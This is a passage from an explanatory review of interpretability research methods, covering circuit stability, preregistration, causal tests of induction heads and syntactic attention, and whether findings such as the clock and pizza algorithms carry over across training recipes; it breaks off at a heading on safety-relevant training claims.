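This is good evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable, but not that GPT-2 small uses many mechanisms. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and a third of the circuits had only 10 connections. Many therefore reproduced the behaviour poorly, and circuits that do so can fail in different ways. Makou and colleagues used one discovery method and kept circuits that recovered most of their model's accuracy. The two studies are compatible because circuits that work well can be interchangeable even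 if a wider range of defensible settings often produces circuits that don't.

#### Variation from the choice of prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) looked for the source of the instability. For each prompt, they calculated exactly how much altering each connection in GPT-2 small changed the output. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect. With a popular approximation that saves computing time, it was often larger than the average effect. A discovery method uses these noisy scores to choose which connections to keep, so a small change in a score can add or remove a connection.

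One study repeated circuit discovery on resampled prompts for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 when prompts were drawn with replacement from the original set, and 0.79 when new prompts of the same kind were generated. The lower figure may partly reflect the resampling method, because drawing with replacement leaves out about 37% of the original prompts each time.

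Settings mattered more than prompts. On a task where Llama had to name a year later than a given one, two combinations of settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections with only three in common. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between them. On the task of identifying a recipient, two circuits of six and nine connections shared just one. But every circuit for that task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so none explained much of the model's behavior.

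Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report how much a circuit changes over at least 100 resamples, and tentatively propose an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling it stable. They note that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since some of it might disappear with more prompts or better approximations. Like Mahale, they analysed finished models, so a circuit that is stable by their standard could still be absent from another training run.

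This noise is a particular problem for claims that a circuit changes during training. If two extractions from the same checkpoint share only 56% of their connections, a similar overlap between two checkpoints is no evidence of change. The researcher needs to extract the circuit several times at each checkpoint and show that the circuits differ more between checkpoints than within a checkpoint.

### What preregistration fixes

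Preregistration means fixing hypotheses, metrics and decision rules in writing before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from trying many analyses and reporting the one they like best. Before the main analysis, Mahale committed a plan to a public repository and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. The plan set 20% disagreement as the threshold for instability, so readers know Mahale didn't choose this figure to suit the result.

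Fixed thresholds also make failures harder to explain away. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that without them a researcher can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. The paper credits three of its most useful results to failures that the thresholds made clear. One was that, late in training, a common shortcut for estimating a component's effect ranked components in nearly the reverse of their measured order.

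How much outsiders can rely on a plan depends on how the researchers recorded it. *Before the Word* (2026), a study of how small language models retrieve names from descriptions, kept its plan as an internal document. The researchers computed a SHA-256 code for each file before taking the main measurements, and they list every departure from the plan. If anyone changed a file afterward, its code would no longer match. Readers still have to take the date of the codes on trust, whereas a public registry would supply an independent date.

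A preregistered study still needs enough runs. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) registered four hypotheses about how small language models link words to what they refer to. For one of them, it planned a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on five pairs of runs in each of nine training conditions, and required a significant result in all nine. The two-sided test cannot reach p < 0.05 with only five pairs, so it could never have confirmed the hypothesis. The one-sided test could have confirmed it only if all 45 pairs differed in the predicted direction.

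Registering several tests doesn't remove the need to correct for them either. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* makes no correction across its four hypotheses, on the grounds that each concerns a separate prediction. This is reasonable if the paper reports all four results and draws a separate conclusion from each, but it would not be if one success out of four counted as support for a single theory. A claim that requires all nine conditions to succeed needs no correction, because each extra test makes success less likely.

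A plan can also commit the researcher to a misleading measure. Mahale registered a comparison between how often the claims differed and how often the circuits' behaviour differed. The claims differed more often, by 33 percentage points, well above the registered threshold of 10. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the gap fell below the threshold at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six it reversed. Mahale reports both the planned result and the comparison by size, and warns that the planned result alone would mislead. Departing from a plan is legitimate if readers can see both analyses and know which came first.

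Public checkpoints also complicate preregistration in studies of training. Many papers have already described the Pythia runs, so a researcher who registers a hypothesis about them may have seen part of the answer. Training new runs with different seeds avoids this problem. Howe registered the forecasting rule for induction heads before applying it to new runs, so the rule's failure when the learning rate was halved was as informative as its earlier successes.

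## From things that change together to things that cause each other

Extra seeds and a fixed analysis plan can show that two things reliably change at the same point in training, but not that one causes the other. Suppose that in each of 30 runs, a structure A forms at a different step, and an ability B always appears shortly afterwards. This rules out coincidence. It also makes the training schedule an unlikely explanation, because a schedule acts at the same step in every run. But a third change, C, could still cause both A and B if it also happens at a different step in each run.

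In a transformer, C could be something as general as later layers learning to use the output of earlier ones. Every structure that needs two layers, and every ability that depends on such a structure, would become possible at about that time. A might then have no effect on B. Removing the overall trend from both curves doesn't solve this, since C changes both at the same moment. A consistent order doesn't solve it either, since C may take longer to produce B than to produce A.

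### What a finished model can't show

Researchers often look for causes by ablation, switching off a component of a trained model and measuring what the model can still do. Saphra argues in *The Gradient* that a structure in a trained model may be a leftover of its history, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never had a function. She explains in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* how ablation can mislead in both directions in such cases.

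- **Removal can do damage even though the component is no longer useful.** A model may replace an early method with a better one after other parts of the network have adapted to the old component's output. Switching the component off then disturbs those parts.
- **Removal can be harmless even though the model needed the component to learn.** Saphra's comparison is with webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal has wings.

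Singh and colleagues found a further problem, caused by redundancy, in their small transformers. The second layer of their main network had eight attention heads. Removing the strongest from the finished network reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet several of these heads could do much of the task alone. When the researchers retrained the network with only one second-layer head active, once for each head, all eight versions ended up nearly perfect but learned more slowly than the full network. The spare heads had apparently sped up learning, which removing them from the finished network could not have revealed.

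Saphra also distinguishes evidence about one trained model from evidence about a population of runs. Her example is syntactic attention in BERT, where some heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. In 2019, two groups reported that such heads exist and that removing them harms the model more than removing other heads. Both results concern single trained models.

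Saphra and her co-authors looked across Sellam and colleagues' 25 BERT models and found no significant correlation between the strength of syntactic attention and either loss or grammatical ability. Saphra suggests that the models may have differed too little across seeds for an effect to show. A structure can be essential and still show no correlation if every run has enough of it. Even if they had found a correlation, it could have come from a shared cause. In either case, the next step was to change syntactic attention during training.

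### Three lines of evidence about induction heads

The claim that induction heads produce in-context learning is a good test case because Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for it. They distinguished the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning from the stronger claim that the heads account for most of it. The table gives the grades for the stronger claim. MLPs are layers that process each token separately, and most language models alternate them with attention layers.

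| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear in the same window | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Altering the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |

#### Appearing together

More than three-quarters of the final amount of in-context learning develops in the window when induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues warn against reading this as the share of in-context learning that the heads cause, because the heads and the in-context learning might both result from the model learning to combine layers. For large models, they had only about 15 checkpoints, with the step number doubling between most of them, so their measurements show only roughly whether the two changes coincided.

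An outside cause is harder to exclude than the main text of "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests. The paper says that the window in which induction heads form does not seem to match any scheduled change in training. But its technical details place the window for small models at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion. The one-layer models went through the same schedule without forming induction heads or gaining much in-context learning, so the schedule can't be sufficient by itself.

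#### Altering the architecture

An attention head finds a token by its key, a vector that works like a label. Normally, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to that label. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the two keys directly:

new key = w × key of this token + (1 − w) × key of the previous token

The model learns a separate value of w, between 0 and 1, for each head. A single layer can then do what normally takes two. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner than usual. We would expect both results if induction heads drive in-context learning.

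The one-layer result is strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning could not develop until attention layers combined, since a one-layer model has only one attention layer. It doesn't show that induction heads account for most in-context learning in larger models, where other mechanisms could form at the same time. Mixing keys might also help a head use pairs of neighbouring words for purposes other than induction.

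#### Removing the heads

In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Models with MLPs are harder to interpret because attention and MLP layers interact. In a six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) shows why ablations need comparisons. It removed the strongest induction head from small public models and compared the resulting loss of copying ability with the loss from removing each of 24 random heads. In three models, removing the induction head reduced copying significantly more (p = 0.04, the smallest value possible with 24 comparisons). The effect was weak or non-significant in the GPT-2 models. But removing the whole MLP block from the same layer did at least as much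 damage as removing the head. The paper therefore concludes only that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, not that they matter more than the MLPs.

### A second measure of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion about which heads matter. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

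The ablations covered 12 public models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The main measure was few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples (ten in this study). Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap grew with model size.

Strong induction heads tend to score fairly high as function-vector heads, which complicates the initial finding that removing induction heads does more harm than removing random heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage.

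This procedure isolates heads that do mainly one job. It can't say how to divide the credit for heads that do both.

Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from what each group measured. Their score, the difference in loss between an early and a late token, can grow whenever earlier text helps with prediction, even if the text demonstrates no task. Yin and Steinhardt tried this measure too:

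| Measure | Heads whose removal does more damage |
|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | Function-vector heads, especially in larger models |
| Difference in loss between tokens | Induction heads in models above 345 million parameters, by a margin that shrinks with size |

So both groups can be right about what they measured. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the most important reason for the disagreement, but it can't be the only one. In their smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the difference in loss no more than removing random heads did, while in the small attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads accounted for nearly all of that difference. The studies also differed in model design and in the rule for sparing overlapping heads, and either could explain the remaining disagreement.

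The kind of copying tested also matters. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models without their token-level induction heads paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. These paraphrases would fail a test of exact wording but might not change the score on a test of meaning.

#### What the heads did earlier in training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared. Function-vector heads therefore can't easily explain the early improvement, even though they matter most in the finished models.

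Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do several jobs at once, so their induction scores fall as they take on new ones. Ablations of finished models can't show whether function-vector heads could have formed without induction, so Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training.

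*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) uses a related approach in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. It masks part of the training loss so that predicting the next token by induction never lowers the loss. This suppresses copying throughout training, allowing a study of whether and when more abstract forms of in-context learning develop without it.

### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

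Chen and colleagues carried out the experiment that Saphra's argument calls for. In ordinary BERT runs, syntactic attention rose sharply at around step 20,000, and scores on a grammar test jumped soon afterwards. To find out whether the first change caused the second, they added a term to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The grammar test consists of pairs of sentences, and a model scores a point when it rates the grammatical one as more likely, so guessing would give 0.5. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps, with standard errors:

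| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |

Rewarding syntactic attention made it appear earlier, along with the jump in grammatical ability. Penalising syntactic attention prevented both. If a shared cause had produced the two changes independently, altering one should not have affected the other.

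The rewarded models also help rule out the possibility that the penalty lowered the grammar score just by making the model worse in general. They had the highest loss of the three groups, but their grammar score was as good as normal.

The penalised models still scored well above 0.5, so they had learned a good deal of grammar without syntactic attention, which Chen and colleagues call necessary for complex grammar. They report the drop of 0.07 as significant, but in the printed figures it is only about 1.9 times its standard error, so its significance again depends on rounding. The shifts in timing are stronger evidence for the causal claim than this one comparison.

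The penalty may also have had a more direct effect. It applies to the strongest attention between linked words in any head, so it makes it harder for the model to attend to those words at all. A model that can't easily attend to the subject of a sentence may produce the wrong verb form, whether or not it would normally have used specialised heads to do so.

Chen and colleagues also lifted the penalty at different steps. Brief suppression made syntactic attention appear sooner and more strongly. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and with long enough suppression the sharp rise never came. The final models were worst when the penalty ended at around step 6,000, during an earlier transition in which penalised models learned an alternative strategy. A researcher who had tried only one duration could have concluded that suppression helps or that it does harm, depending on the duration.

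### Holding part of the computation fixed

Singh and colleagues studied why induction heads form so suddenly. They gave each network two labeled images, then repeated one of the images without its label, and the network had to predict the label. This requires carrying information forward from the previous token, matching the repeated image to its first appearance, and copying the label.

A simple model shows how three parts that each learn smoothly can produce a sudden change. Suppose the output is the product of three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and should equal 1:

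loss = ½ × (1 − *abc*)²

The slope of the loss with respect to *a* is −(1 − *abc*) × *bc*. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the slope has a size of about 0.01, so *a* barely changes. If *b* and *c* are already 1 while *a* is still 0.1, the size is 0.9, and *a* changes about 90 times as fast. When all three train together, each changes slowly until the others have grown, so the loss stays on a plateau before it drops.

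Singh and colleagues tested this idea by clamping, which means holding part of the network's internal activity at its ideal value throughout training while the rest learns. They clamped different parts and compared the loss curves:

- Fixing one first-layer head so that it always attended to the previous token made little difference.
- Supplying the second layer with perfect first-layer output cut the length of the sudden drop by about 60%.
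- Fixing the whole matching operation, so that only copying had to be learned, removed the plateau, and the loss fell smoothly from the start.

The result held for all five sets of initial weights tested. It shows that a sudden drop in loss doesn't require one part of the network to form suddenly. Measurements at the checkpoints of an ordinary run would have suggested the opposite. Copying seemed to emerge abruptly when Singh and colleagues tracked it this way, because its progress depended on the other parts.

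Clamping has side effects. Singh and colleagues note that their first-layer clamp makes the task slightly easier, because it separates signals that the network would normally have to disentangle. They also fixed the first layer's weights at the values from a fully trained network. Learning was much faster when that network had the same initial seed as the new one, so the effect depended on where the fixed weights came from as well as what they did.

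They also varied the strength of one clamp. At the weakest setting, a second-layer head ignored the distinction between right and wrong labels, and at the strongest it attended only to the right label. As the clamp grew stronger, the loss curve changed gradually from a plateau followed by a drop to a smooth decline. This graded response is better evidence of causation than a comparison of only the two extremes. Unexpectedly, the network also learned smoothly when the head attended only to the wrong label, by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one.

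### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues intervened on saved Pythia checkpoints. When they took attention patterns from just after a jump in ability and imposed them on the checkpoint from just before the jump, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the missing ability. They changed only the attention patterns, not the weights, and plotted one run for each of four tasks.

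This counts against the explanation that the rest of the earlier network couldn't yet do the task. It could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right tokens. But identifying those tokens can be most of the task. In the sentence about a giver and a recipient, the earlier checkpoint attended heavily to the giver, John, and the later one mainly to Mary, the correct answer. Imposing the later pattern therefore comes close to giving the earlier network the answer, and it doesn't show what made the attention change during training.

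They chose the heads by altering each one separately and keeping those that most increased the probability of the right answer on the same prompt. Selecting heads on one prompt and testing them on another would be fairer. There is some evidence that the same heads matter across prompts. In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, heads selected with different copying prompts overlapped, on average, almost five times as much as randomly chosen heads, although in one run the ratio was only 1.4.

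Baherwani and colleagues also changed training on artificial tasks where the correct attention pattern is known. They added a constant to the attention scores for the relevant positions. In one task, each output depended on eight of sixteen input bits. Normal models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but models with the added constant learned the task in under 1,000.

In a second task, rows of coloured cells changed according to local rules. With 512 cells per row, no normal model made progress in 10,000 steps, but guided models began to improve after about 100. The loss for this task is an average over three seeds.

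These results show that the calculation after attention is not the main obstacle. The correct attention patterns in these tasks depend only on position, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that content-dependent patterns, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently.

### A minimal experiment

Suppose a researcher suspects that structure A enables ability B, and can delay A with a penalty like the one Chen and colleagues used. A small experiment could use 20 runs, with each of five seeds trained in four ways: normally, with a sham penalty, with a weak penalty on A, and with a strong penalty on A.

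The researcher runs each seed under all four conditions and compares each delayed run with its counterpart from the same seed. To save computing time, a seed's four runs can branch from one checkpoint saved well before A forms.

A sham penalty disturbs training about as much as the real one but doesn't target A. For syntactic attention, it could penalise attention between random pairs of words the same distance apart as the grammatically linked ones. The researcher should adjust its strength in trial runs until it raises the loss about as much as the real penalty does. If B appears just as late with the sham penalty, the delay probably comes from the general disturbance. The sham runs also show how much the timing changes when a run is disturbed without targeting A, which matters because altering even a single weight early in training can lead to a different solution.

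If A enables B, delaying A for longer should delay B for longer. Researchers can test this by using several strengths of the penalty meant to delay A. They have to check that the penalty did delay A in each run, because otherwise the run can't test the claim.

**A prediction about timing.** Before training, the researcher should write down when B will appear under each explanation. Suppose B normally follows A by 1,000 steps:

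| Condition | A forms at step | B, if A enables it | B, if a shared cause produces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Sham penalty | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Weak penalty | 7,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Strong penalty | 10,000 | 11,000 | 6,000 |

The gap between A and B can vary. In Howe's forecasting study, a rule that scaled the gap to the length of the wait worked better than a constant one, so the researcher should specify which kind of gap they expect. If B moves by about half as much as A, that would suggest that A helps B develop but that B can also develop without it.

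If B comes later with the strong penalty than with the sham in all five seeds, the one-sided p-value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. This test uses only the direction of the difference, so B counts as later if it never appears in the strong-penalty run but does appear in the matching sham run.

A sham penalty can't rule out every side effect. The real penalty might still harm B directly if the model needs to look at the penalised words for some other reason. The best check is to delay A in a second, unrelated way, such as changing the architecture or the data. If both methods delay B by about as much as they delay A, a side effect is an unlikely explanation.

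## Whether a finding carries over to other training recipes and larger models

Suppose delaying structure A delays ability B in every seed of the 20-run experiment described above. All 20 runs still share a model size, a dataset and a learning-rate schedule. If A enables B only with that model size, dataset or schedule, a hundred more seeds would give the same result as the first five. New seeds only show how much results vary by chance within one recipe, so researchers have to change the recipe to find out whether the result depends on it.

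*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tests separately whether a finding holds across model sizes and across seeds. It tracks attention heads that may help Pythia models tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word. The heads developed similarly in one model with 14 million parameters and one with 410 million. An appendix then tests whether they also do so across nine seeds of the smaller model, which agreement between two sizes can't show.

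### The clock and the pizza

How small networks learn modular addition is the best-studied example of a finding that depends on the training recipe. Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this addition. The network placed each number on a circle and added the angles. On the 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, which add up to 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. This algorithm became known as the clock.

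Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformer designs on addition modulo 59. The design with normal attention learned the clock algorithm, which places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. The other design had constant attention, so it always weighted both numbers equally. It also reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points.

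The average of two points on a circle lies halfway between them, so the average of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 on a 12-hour clock has its halfway point on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can identify the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the point. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm. It fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle because their halfway point is always the centre, even when their sums differ. For example, 2 and 8 add up to 10, while 3 and 9 add up to 0.

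The two algorithms give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w = 2πk/59, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula approaches zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its output scores and the clock formula 75%. The network used several circles with different frequencies, so numbers opposite each other on one circle were closer together on another. It answered 33% of problems correctly with one circle and 91% with three.

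The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm requires only absolute values, which the network's other layers can compute easily. Zhong and colleagues looked for the boundary between the two by training networks with random widths and random attention strengths, from constant attention at the weak end to normal attention at the strong end. The networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the clock algorithm when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Training the standard design at one width with more seeds would not have revealed this boundary.

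Even this map covers only the networks that arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for future work.

### Combining shuffles instead of numbers

Modular addition is what mathematicians call a group operation. So is doing one shuffle of five cards after another, which gives one of 120 possible shuffles. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether networks solve all such tasks in the same way.

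Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and picks the answer whose matrix best matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm is the same as the clock algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues trained two network designs on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and concluded that every network used this algorithm.

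However, across 50 seeds of the five-card task, networks differed in which of the group's several basic representations they learned, and how many. The simplest representation, which records only whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps, consistently came first. After that, the order did not strictly follow complexity, and networks that learned the same representations could learn them in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality (shared principles) and against strong universality (the same components in every network).

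Later work disputed even the shared principle. As McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and described a different algorithm based on cosets. Cosets are equal blocks into which a group divides, such as the odd and even hours on a clock. The researchers' accounts thus differed even though the training recipe was the same. The earlier account had explained 85% of the variation in the outputs of the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, so a good fit did not settle which description was right.

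### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

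Each list is a coset. A prime number such as 59 has no useful cosets, but a neuron can still respond to a band of neighbouring numbers on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different bands, and the right answer is where the bands overlap.

The experiments covered networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and many widths, seeds and moduli. A simple wave closely fitted most first-layer neurons in every design, and most networks stayed fully accurate when fitted waves replaced their neurons. Fitting the later layers of transformers required more complicated waves.

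McCracken and colleagues also explained a disagreement about how many frequencies networks learn. Theoretical work on networks with one hidden layer had found every possible frequency (29 for addition modulo 59), while experiments on transformers had found between three and eight. They showed that adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding (a learned list of numbers for each input) reduces the count to a handful. Neither group could have discovered this by repeating its own experiment with more seeds.

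The main doubt about the abstract algorithm is how much it rules out. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that follows a wave fits their definition, so the claim depends on the evidence that neurons do follow waves, which is broad for modular addition. They conjecture that the algorithm extends to all group operations, but they tested no groups between modular addition and shuffles.

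Whether networks agree therefore depends on how coarsely researchers describe them:

| Description | How far it carries over |
|---|---|
| Waves of several frequencies overlap at the right answer | To all the designs McCracken and colleagues tested |
| The network adds angles or averages points | Depends on attention and width |
| The network uses a handful of frequencies | Depends on depth and on how it receives its input |
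| The network uses certain frequencies or representations | Varies between seeds |

A coarse description applies to more networks but supports fewer predictions. For example, a researcher who knows that a network uses the pizza algorithm can predict which sums it will get wrong if only one circle is left intact, but a researcher who knows only that waves overlap at the right answer can't. Researchers should therefore choose the level of description before they compare networks. Otherwise, they can make almost any disagreement between networks disappear by describing them more vaguely.

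### Attention heads across seeds and sizes

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* distinguishes five ways components of two language models can correspond: function, position, time of development, relation to other components, and location in the space of possible weights. As described earlier, heads that attend to the previous token developed at similar times across the PolyPythias seeds, but their positions matched less closely.

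The paper also found that in larger models, this attention began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Curves from models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95, slightly below the average for models of the same size, though the earlier caution about correlating such curves also applies here. All four sizes shared the same training data, so the comparison can't show whether the timing would be similar with different data. Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so the paper leaves untested whether heads in different models serve the same function.

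*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares four seeds of a two-layer language model. Every run had at least one previous-token head and one induction head, but the number of heads did not carry over, since two runs had two of each. The researchers had sorted the heads of the original run into types by how a version of the local learning coefficient changed during training. The same sorting mostly worked on the three new seeds, but it mislabelled a previous-token head in one of them.

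### Training on brackets before text

In 2025, Hu and colleagues reported that a language model with 1 billion parameters needed a third less text if it first trained briefly on an artificial language of matched brackets. That figure came from one run. Two studies from 2026 tested whether this improvement carries over.

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, trained models on one of four bracket languages and then on one of six European languages, using three model sizes and two tokenizers. They ran each setup with three seeds and measured how much sooner or later the model reached the same loss as one that had skipped the brackets. The table shows the results for the smallest models.

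| Tokenizer | Gain in all three seeds | Gains and losses | Loss in all three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 15 setups | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma | 5 setups | 14 | 5 |

In 22 of the 48 setups, the brackets helped with some seeds and hurt with others. If every result were a coin toss, about 6 setups would show a gain in all three seeds, 6 a loss in all three, and 36 a mixture. There were 20 consistent gains, well above the number expected by chance, and 6 consistent losses, which is about the number expected.

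With the Llama tokenizer, one bracket language produced gains in all 18 runs across the six languages. With the Gemma tokenizer, the same bracket language produced losses in all three seeds for both Albanian and Finnish. Those losses may be chance, but the number of consistent gains also fell from 15 to 5, which suggests that the tokenizer matters. Riazhskykh and colleagues note that the Gemma tokenizer splits the numbers that stand for brackets into separate digits, which may be part of the reason. Running more seeds with the Llama tokenizer alone could not have revealed this difference.

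*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* covers models with up to 7 billion parameters and four mixtures of training text. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, average test scores rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of size and mixture. Almost all of these results come from single runs. The exception is the three-seed comparison described earlier, in which the average gain was stable but the effect on grammar changed sign.

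The researchers ran that comparison on the mixture with the largest gain at 3 billion parameters. It shows that the gain there was not due to a lucky seed, but it doesn't show how noisy the other mixtures are, including OLMo3, where the model of that size gained nothing. The three repeated gains had a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points, so a gap of almost 2 points between mixtures looks far too large to be noise. However, the effect of the brackets fluctuated more than twice as much between checkpoints on OLMo3, so its results may also vary more between seeds.

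The effect on grammar also changed sign with model size. On the mixture used for the repeats, it was +0.3 points at 500 million parameters, +1.6 at 1 billion and −0.3 at 3 billion. Much of this pattern could be noise, because the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 across seeds of the same 3-billion-parameter model.

The paper attributes the overall gains to better retrieval of earlier text. Scores on a retrieval test improved in all 12 combinations but fell slightly in one of the three repeated seeds, so this explanation is less well supported than the gain itself. At 7 billion parameters, the average score was higher at all four training checkpoints compared, but these comparisons come from one pair of runs and count as one replicate.

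The results may be steadier than those of Riazhskykh and colleagues because each training step used 32 times as much text, which makes the updates less noisy. The steadiness could also come from training on about 32 times as much text in total, or from judging the models mainly by test scores instead of loss. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

### Testing a prediction on a new recipe or size

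The best test of transfer is to fix a prediction using small models and then score it on a recipe or size that was not used to form it. Howe's forecasts of induction heads, described earlier, were tested this way. They failed when the learning rate was halved, revealing a dependence on learning rate that 30 seeds of the original recipe had not.

The prediction needs a unit that applies to both recipes. In the Pythia models, attention to the previous token rises at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. If a developer halves the batch size, the rise could still come at around step 1,000, which is now after 1 billion tokens, or it could still take about 2 billion tokens and come at around step 2,000. The researcher has to choose which of these to predict before training.

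The prediction also needs a range. For one new run of the same recipe, the usual 95% range is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation between the n existing runs and t is the multiplier introduced earlier. This is about 2.4 standard deviations either way with ten runs and 5.0 with three. A new recipe or size needs a wider range, because results also vary between recipes, and runs of a single recipe can't show by how much.

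For a claim about recipes in general, the recipe is the unit of analysis. The earlier formula for runs and prompts applies again, with recipes in place of runs and runs in place of prompts. For K recipes with R runs each, the variance of the overall average is

σ_recipe² / K + σ_run² / (K × R)

The table shows the standard error for 12 runs when both standard deviations equal 1.

| Recipes | Runs per recipe | Standard error |
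|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.41 |

Running 12 recipes once each gives the most precise average, but the researcher can't tell an unusual recipe from an unlucky seed. Six recipes with two runs each are a reasonable compromise. The formula assumes that the recipes are a random sample of those the claim covers. Researchers rarely have such a sample, and they can't have one if the claim covers models larger than any they trained.

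Predictions about larger models are therefore extrapolations, and they can fail even when the smaller models give similar results. For example, in the PolyPythias weight statistics, the first transition came much later on average at 410 million parameters than at any of the four smaller sizes. A researcher should also score a simple alternative prediction, such as "the same step as in the smaller models". If it does equally well, the test doesn't support a more elaborate rule about size.

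If the prediction fails, changing one setting at a time can show which one was responsible. The researcher can then revise the rule, but the revised rule needs to be tested on another recipe or model size, because the models that exposed the failure were used to revise it.

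## The evidence behind training claims that bear on safety

Some claims about how dangerous behaviour develops depend on a single training run, while others draw on more than a hundred.

### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misalignment

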